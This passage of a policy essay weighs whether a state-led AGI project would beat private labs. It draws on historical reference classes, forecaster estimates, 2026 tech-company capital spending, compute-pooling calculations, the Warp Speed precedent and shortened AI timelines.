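Events in the United States since 2024 have mostly supported Lockwood's view, and even the Genesis Mission relies on private companies for its models. Other governments have been more active. A follow-up paper by Sitaraman and Karun Parek, summarised in Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence*, uses case studies from nine countries or blocs and sorts their programmes into outsourcing, collaborative networks, fusion of state and company, and true public options. Three of these four approaches can leave much of the development work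 to outside organisations, so growth in the number of public AI programmes doesn't mean that governments are catching up with the frontier labs.

### Bell Labs

Bell Labs helped to found AI and produced much of modern communications technology, so each side would like to use it as evidence. It was a private laboratory, but the government regulated the prices of its parent company, the telephone monopoly AT&T. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that Bell Labs is an example of what a *regulated* monopoly can do, because AT&T's regulated profits paid for it. They are responding to people who cite the laboratory in defence of today's technology giants.

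That is a fair reply, but it does not make Bell Labs a precedent for a state AGI project, because the government did not choose Bell Labs' research projects or receive most of the results. Bell Labs does not resemble a frontier lab either. Its researchers could spend many years on a problem because AT&T's income was secure, whereas frontier labs are trying to release models before their competitors do.

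In 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, the government reached an antitrust settlement with AT&T that confined the company to its regulated communications business and made it license its patents widely. Jamison (2026), in *On AI's 70th Birthday, A Warning About Excessive Regulation*, says this settlement and a similar one with IBM might have slowed AI down, but concedes that nobody can know.

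Few commentators use Bell Labs to argue about how soon AGI will arrive. *The Next Bell Labs* is about the kind of research frontier AI companies do, and proposes that they house a new laboratory for fundamental research. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) comes a little closer to the question of timing, arguing that some market power may encourage innovation in AI and that breaking it up could backfire.

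Dubach's *Do Not Disturb My Circles* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying he would have "left AI in the lab for longer" and done more scientific work if ChatGPT had not forced him into a commercial race. If he is right, a protected laboratory like Bell Labs would have released general-purpose AI later than competing companies did.

### Who usually builds first?

A larger sample of cases comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025) examines whether each of 35 American innovations came from a government-led project, using a definition that closely matches that of a state AGI project. It sorts the innovations into five reference classes.

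| Reference class | Government-led share |
|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies, which spread across the economy | 40% |
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build | 63% |
| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| Megaprojects costing more than 0.1% of American GDP | 78% |
| Historically significant AI models | 23% |

Advanced AI arguably belongs in all five classes. Anderson-Samways and Delaney used a simple regression to estimate how much each feature changes the chance of a government-led project. With equal weight on every class, the model gives a 59% chance that such a project builds the first advanced AI. The 90% interval runs from 21% to 88%, so wide that the data can hardly settle the question. Equal weighting is also hard to defend, because the AI class is the most specific. That class also has the lowest share, so giving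 it more weight lowers the estimate.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney then ran a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. They asked how likely it was that a government-led project would build and acquire the first system that makes leading teams' research on AI algorithms ten times faster, assuming that someone develops it in the United States by 2035. Participants gave an average probability of 34%, with a 90% interval of 11% to 61%. The experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%.

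The 34% breaks down into 14% for a consortium of several labs, 9% for a contract with one company, 4% each for a government laboratory and for nationalisation midway through the work, and 3% for legally compelling a company. One participant noted that the historical data contained no nationalisations. Eight of the eleven raised their overall estimates because of the historical data, but most of their final answers stayed close to their first ones.

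These figures record who built a technology first but don't measure how fast they built it, so a high government share can't show that governments are quick. The dataset counts a government that spends thirty years on something no company wants as a success, the same as one that beats a dozen companies in three years. The sample also includes only technologies that somebody did develop, which excludes failed attempts such as DARPA's general-purpose expert system.

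Critics of Aschenbrenner's forecast point out that militaries depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computing, yet the government is just a customer for most of these, and often not the largest. It keeps a bomber's design secret without taking over the power stations that supply the factory. If AI is a general input like electricity, the government could protect its military uses the same way and leave the labs in private hands. Aschenbrenner's defenders answer that AI, unlike electricity, has a choke point, because training the best models takes enormous clusters of chips, which a government could guard as it guards uranium enrichment.

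This seems to conflict with the 57% share for technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses because the two sides count different things. Anderson-Samways and Delaney left out technologies developed largely outside the United States, including electricity, railways and the internal combustion engine. They also recorded who led the original development, while the critics look at who owns and runs the technology afterwards. Both sides include the internet, but Anderson-Samways and Delaney treat ARPANET as a government-led consortium, while the critics list the internet among the technologies that governments left to private industry.

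## Do private money, scattered talent and commercial compute break the comparison?

At its peak, the Manhattan Project spent about 0.4% of American GDP in a year. NASA, including its work outside Apollo, spent about 0.8% at its peak. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, converts those shares into about $122 billion and $244 billion a year in today's economy. Amazon alone expects to spend $220 billion on capital investment in 2026.

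### Private spending is already on Apollo's scale

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds up five technology companies' latest spending plans for 2026 to as much as $828 billion. The figures below for each company's spending as a share of GDP use the top of its range and a round $32 trillion for American GDP in 2026.

| | Dollars a year | Share of American GDP |
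|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | $122 billion (2025 equivalent) | 0.4% |
| NASA, peak year | $244 billion (2025 equivalent) | 0.8% |
| Amazon, 2026 | $220 billion | 0.7% |
| Alphabet (Google), 2026 | $205 billion | 0.6% |
| Microsoft, 2026 | $170 billion | 0.5% |
| Meta, 2026 | $145 billion | 0.5% |
| SpaceX (including xAI), 2026 | $88 billion | 0.3% |
| All five companies | $828 billion | 2.6% |

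Four of the five companies each spend a larger share of GDP than the Manhattan Project did at its peak. Together, the five spend more than three times NASA's peak share.

These figures overstate the companies' effort. The companies invest all over the world, but the figures divide their spending by American GDP alone. Much of the money also has nothing to do with frontier models. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion Amazon invested in the third quarter went to its cloud business, which sells computing of every kind. The five companies are also rivals, so nobody can direct the whole $828 billion at one model.

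Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, avoids the first problem by counting only business spending in the United States on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings. This spending was 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a stable average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. If ordinary computing still accounts for 1.3%, the boom has added spending of about 1.2% of GDP, which equals the Manhattan Project and NASA peaks combined.

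So a government can no longer transform the field just by paying for it. Levin and Maas's minimum for a crash programme is a tenfold increase in spending. Ten times Amazon's 2026 investment would be $2.2 trillion, which is about 7% of American GDP and more than twice the country's defence budget.

Harris and Harris (2025), who want a state project, spent a year working out how one might run. They concluded in *America's Superintelligence Project* that the government would struggle to pay for all of it. Big technology companies were then expecting to invest $300 billion a year, nearly a fifth of Congress's annual appropriations. Harris and Harris propose that private investors keep paying for better models in return for the profits from any that are safe to sell, while the government pays for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

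The best reply is that private investors can withdraw their money. Four of the five companies spent more on investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. On 30 October 2026 the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about this spending. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, describes a shift towards leases, private loans and other borrowing as investment outgrows the companies' own cash. If lenders lost confidence and the companies had to stop, a government that kept paying could well finish first.

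That has not happened yet. In January 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $640 billion that year. By October the total had risen to between $720 billion and $740 billion, and the companies were telling investors to expect more in 2027.

### What a government could do with compute

Berg and Ho asked how large a model the United States could train by the end of 2027 if a state project had Apollo's share of GDP and control of the country's AI chips. They measured size in FLOP, the number of single arithmetic operations used in training. Their calculation goes like this:

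1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, four-fifths of it on hardware.
2. An H100, a standard Nvidia AI chip, performs about 22 billion operations a second for each dollar of its price. Later chips improve on that by 30% a year.
3. All the chips work on one model for 100 days. They run at 40% of their theoretical speed, but use less precise arithmetic that doubles their output.

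This gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho then made a second estimate using the trend in Nvidia's sales instead of a government budget. American buyers were on course to spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware, enough for the equivalent of 27 million H100s and a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, lies between the two estimates and is about 500 times the largest training run before July 2025.

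An Apollo-scale public budget is almost the same size as the private one and would have bought roughly what companies were about to buy anyway, so most of the acceleration has to come from putting the chips under one organisation.

Berg and Ho think the project would be about two years ahead of schedule. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would take four and a half years from mid-2025 to grow 500-fold, so without a project, a run of that size would come around the end of 2029.

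Pooling the labs' chips accounts for about half of the two years. Berg and Ho estimate that it would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, even if the share of its chips used for its biggest training run stayed the same. Suppose the largest lab can do a run of 10²⁸ FLOP today. If its compute grows fourfold a year, it can do a run of 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. If it absorbs its rivals' chips, it can do that run now, a year sooner.

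The other year presumably comes from giving one run a much larger share of the chips than any lab would choose to give it. During those 100 days, the chips could not serve customers or run experiments.

Pooling also raises compute only once, so the merged project has to keep growing afterwards to stay ahead. If its compute only doubled each year, perhaps because investors no longer had rivals to beat, it would reach 16 × 10²⁸ FLOP after two years. The largest lab would have reached the same amount by then on its own.

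Berg and Ho give several reasons for caution. Developers usually work up to a much larger model through smaller experiments and trial runs, which take time no matter how many chips are available. Perhaps partly for this reason, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and human effort than expected. A war over Taiwan might create the political will for a state project but also cut off the project's supply of chips. Extra government demand could also raise chip prices.

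Berg and Ho's baseline is also out of date. Google says that about 65% of its infrastructure investment goes on servers and networking equipment. If Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spend the same share, the four companies would spend around $470 billion on this equipment in 2026, about twice the annual average that Berg and Ho projected for American buyers. The comparison is loose, because the $470 billion is worldwide and includes ordinary servers. Klein also reports tight supplies of AI chips and memory, so compute has probably grown more slowly than spending. But if private compute is ahead of the old trend, private companies would reach a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run before the end of 2029, and a state project would gain less than two years.

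The gain from pooling depends on how evenly the country's chips are divided among the labs. If pooling would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, that project must already hold between a fifth and a quarter of the total. If one lab had half, absorbing all the others would only double its compute, a gain of six months.

State powers look most useful for securing electricity. Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would draw 7.4 gigawatts, compared with an average of 5.7 for New York City. Power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken around five years to build, but developers were already planning 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027. The government could get equipment sooner by using the Defense Production Act to move chosen orders to the front of the queue. It could also requisition power from existing plants near the big data-centre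 sites. Berg and Ho conclude that chips would run short before electricity did.

Physical shortages already seem to matter more than money for some companies. Microsoft cut its 2026 investment forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity. But a government could use its priority powers to help private companies without deciding what they build or taking delivery of it. Private companies can also build very quickly. xAI finished its Colossus cluster in just over four months, when 16 months would normally have been impressive.

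### Would a merged project be run well enough?

More bureaucracy and less innovation could offset a year's gain from pooling. Hadshar and Davidson weigh these effects in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* and say it is unclear which is larger. Wentworth saw the same loss of innovation in fusion research. Hadshar and Davidson also expect China to react, either by merging its own projects or by trying to slow the American one, for example with a blockade of Taiwan. A faster American project might therefore gain little or nothing on China.

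One reader commented that the analysis neglected how well a merged project would be managed. Progress depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and how to fix a failing training run. Two teams with identical chips could move at very different speeds, and a badly run team might lose even with ten times the budget. A single project would probably be run less well than the best of several rivals.

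This seems right as a matter of odds. A country with five labs benefits from whichever turns out to be best managed, without having to know in advance which one that is, while a country with one project depends on that project being managed well. The government could improve its chances by putting the current leading lab in charge, though that lab's methods might not survive the arrival of thousands of people from its competitors.

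In its reply, Forethought tentatively agreed that merging would be more likely to slow things down, but said it might change its mind if a merged project had far more compute. If pooling gains about a year, as Berg and Ho estimate, a merger would be slower overall if disruption and worse management caused more than a year of delay. Nobody has measured that delay, but a year is not long for combining several large companies.

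The labs might also merge without the government. As training gets more expensive, the market may support fewer of them, and any gain from pooling would then come without a state project. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that only one lab would be left. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, a second developer could split the revenue and still cover its costs.

Existing government laboratories are a poor place to put the project. Four of the eleven participants in the workshop for *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* said these laboratories were far behind industry in compute and especially in talent. One added that they had seldom led in information technology.

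The participants also saw ways to lose the people a project would need:

- Military or intelligence control might exclude foreign nationals, a substantial cost given who works at the leading labs.
- Employees who objected to nationalisation might resign.
- If the government compelled one lab to do the work, its staff might move to another company or to a foreign competitor.

Only one participant raised each of these points, and they are opinions rather than findings. Harris and Harris give the first some support. They say that a large fraction of researchers at American frontier labs are Chinese nationals, and they treat this as a security problem. Removing those researchers would make a project safer from spies but almost certainly slower.

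Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists. Most of those they asked from energy, defence and national security, including some inside the government, thought the government would be bad at running a national project day to day. They thought AI moved too fast and the government could not commit people and money quickly enough. This finding carries some weight because Harris and Harris are sympathetic to a national project. They suggest that officials oversee security and control from a distance while the labs do the technical work.

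### The Warp Speed answer

If the state would be bad at running an AI lab, it could contract the work to private labs instead. The usual precedent is Operation Warp Speed, the covid vaccine programme. The economist Sebastien Laye proposed it as a model in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025). Under his plan, the government would define the goal and the tests for reaching it, coordinate compute and power, protect the labs from spies, and fund a few speculative projects. Laye was "certain" that within a year this would produce AI capable of making AI research ten times faster.

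His certainty is poorly supported. Warp Speed is a better match for AI than Los Alamos, but it sped up vaccines by paying manufacturers early, so that the government took on much of the risk of building factories before trials had shown whether the vaccine worked. AI companies are already building huge data centres ahead of the revenue to pay for them, so guaranteed purchases would add much less speed unless investors pulled back.

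Vaccine trials also gave officials a fairly clear test of success, whereas under Laye's plan the government would first have to invent one. Warp Speed backed several companies in parallel. Copying that would preserve the competition between labs but give up the gain from pooling. A contract with one lab wouldn't pool anything either, unless the government also gave it other companies' chips.

Contracting can cause its own delays. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to The Next Web (2026) in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, the dispute began when the company sought assurances that its Claude models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. An appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September. A month earlier, a federal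 court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

That argument was over how the Pentagon could use existing models. An AGI contract would raise the same questions about a more powerful system, and also who decides when to stop training it. But the argument involved only one company and one department, and the Department of Energy lists Anthropic as a Genesis partner.

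### Short forecasts and a late start

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts. All the contributors to its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

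If they are right, start-up delay matters more than almost anything else about a state project. A 28-month delay like the Manhattan Project's, starting in December 2026, would end in April 2029, well over a year after the private labs had built the system. If the system instead arrived at the end of 2035, the same delay would leave 80 months to build it, nearly twice as long as the Manhattan Project took to build the bomb.

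Berg and Ho's timetable has the same problem. They gave their imagined project about two and a half years, from mid-2025 to the end of 2027. If it started in January 2027, it would finish in mid-2029.

A government that acted within a few months could still gain something, since it could pool existing chips rather than build everything from scratch. But it would have to interrupt the leading labs just as AI was starting to speed up their work. If AI had doubled the pace of research, a six-month interruption would prevent as much progress as a one-year interruption would have before.

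Four workshop participants thought the government would probably move too slowly if the system came within several years. One also doubted that officials would notice the milestone, because faster AI research is less striking than something like a new weapon. Harris and Harris similarly think Congress would appropriate enough money only after AI had shown abilities that obviously resembled those of a weapon of mass destruction, and that by then it would be too late to start a reasonably secure project.

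The government could also wait and take over a model that a company had finished or nearly finished. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after someone else had built it. The government would then control AGI, but the private lab's pace would have determined when it was built.
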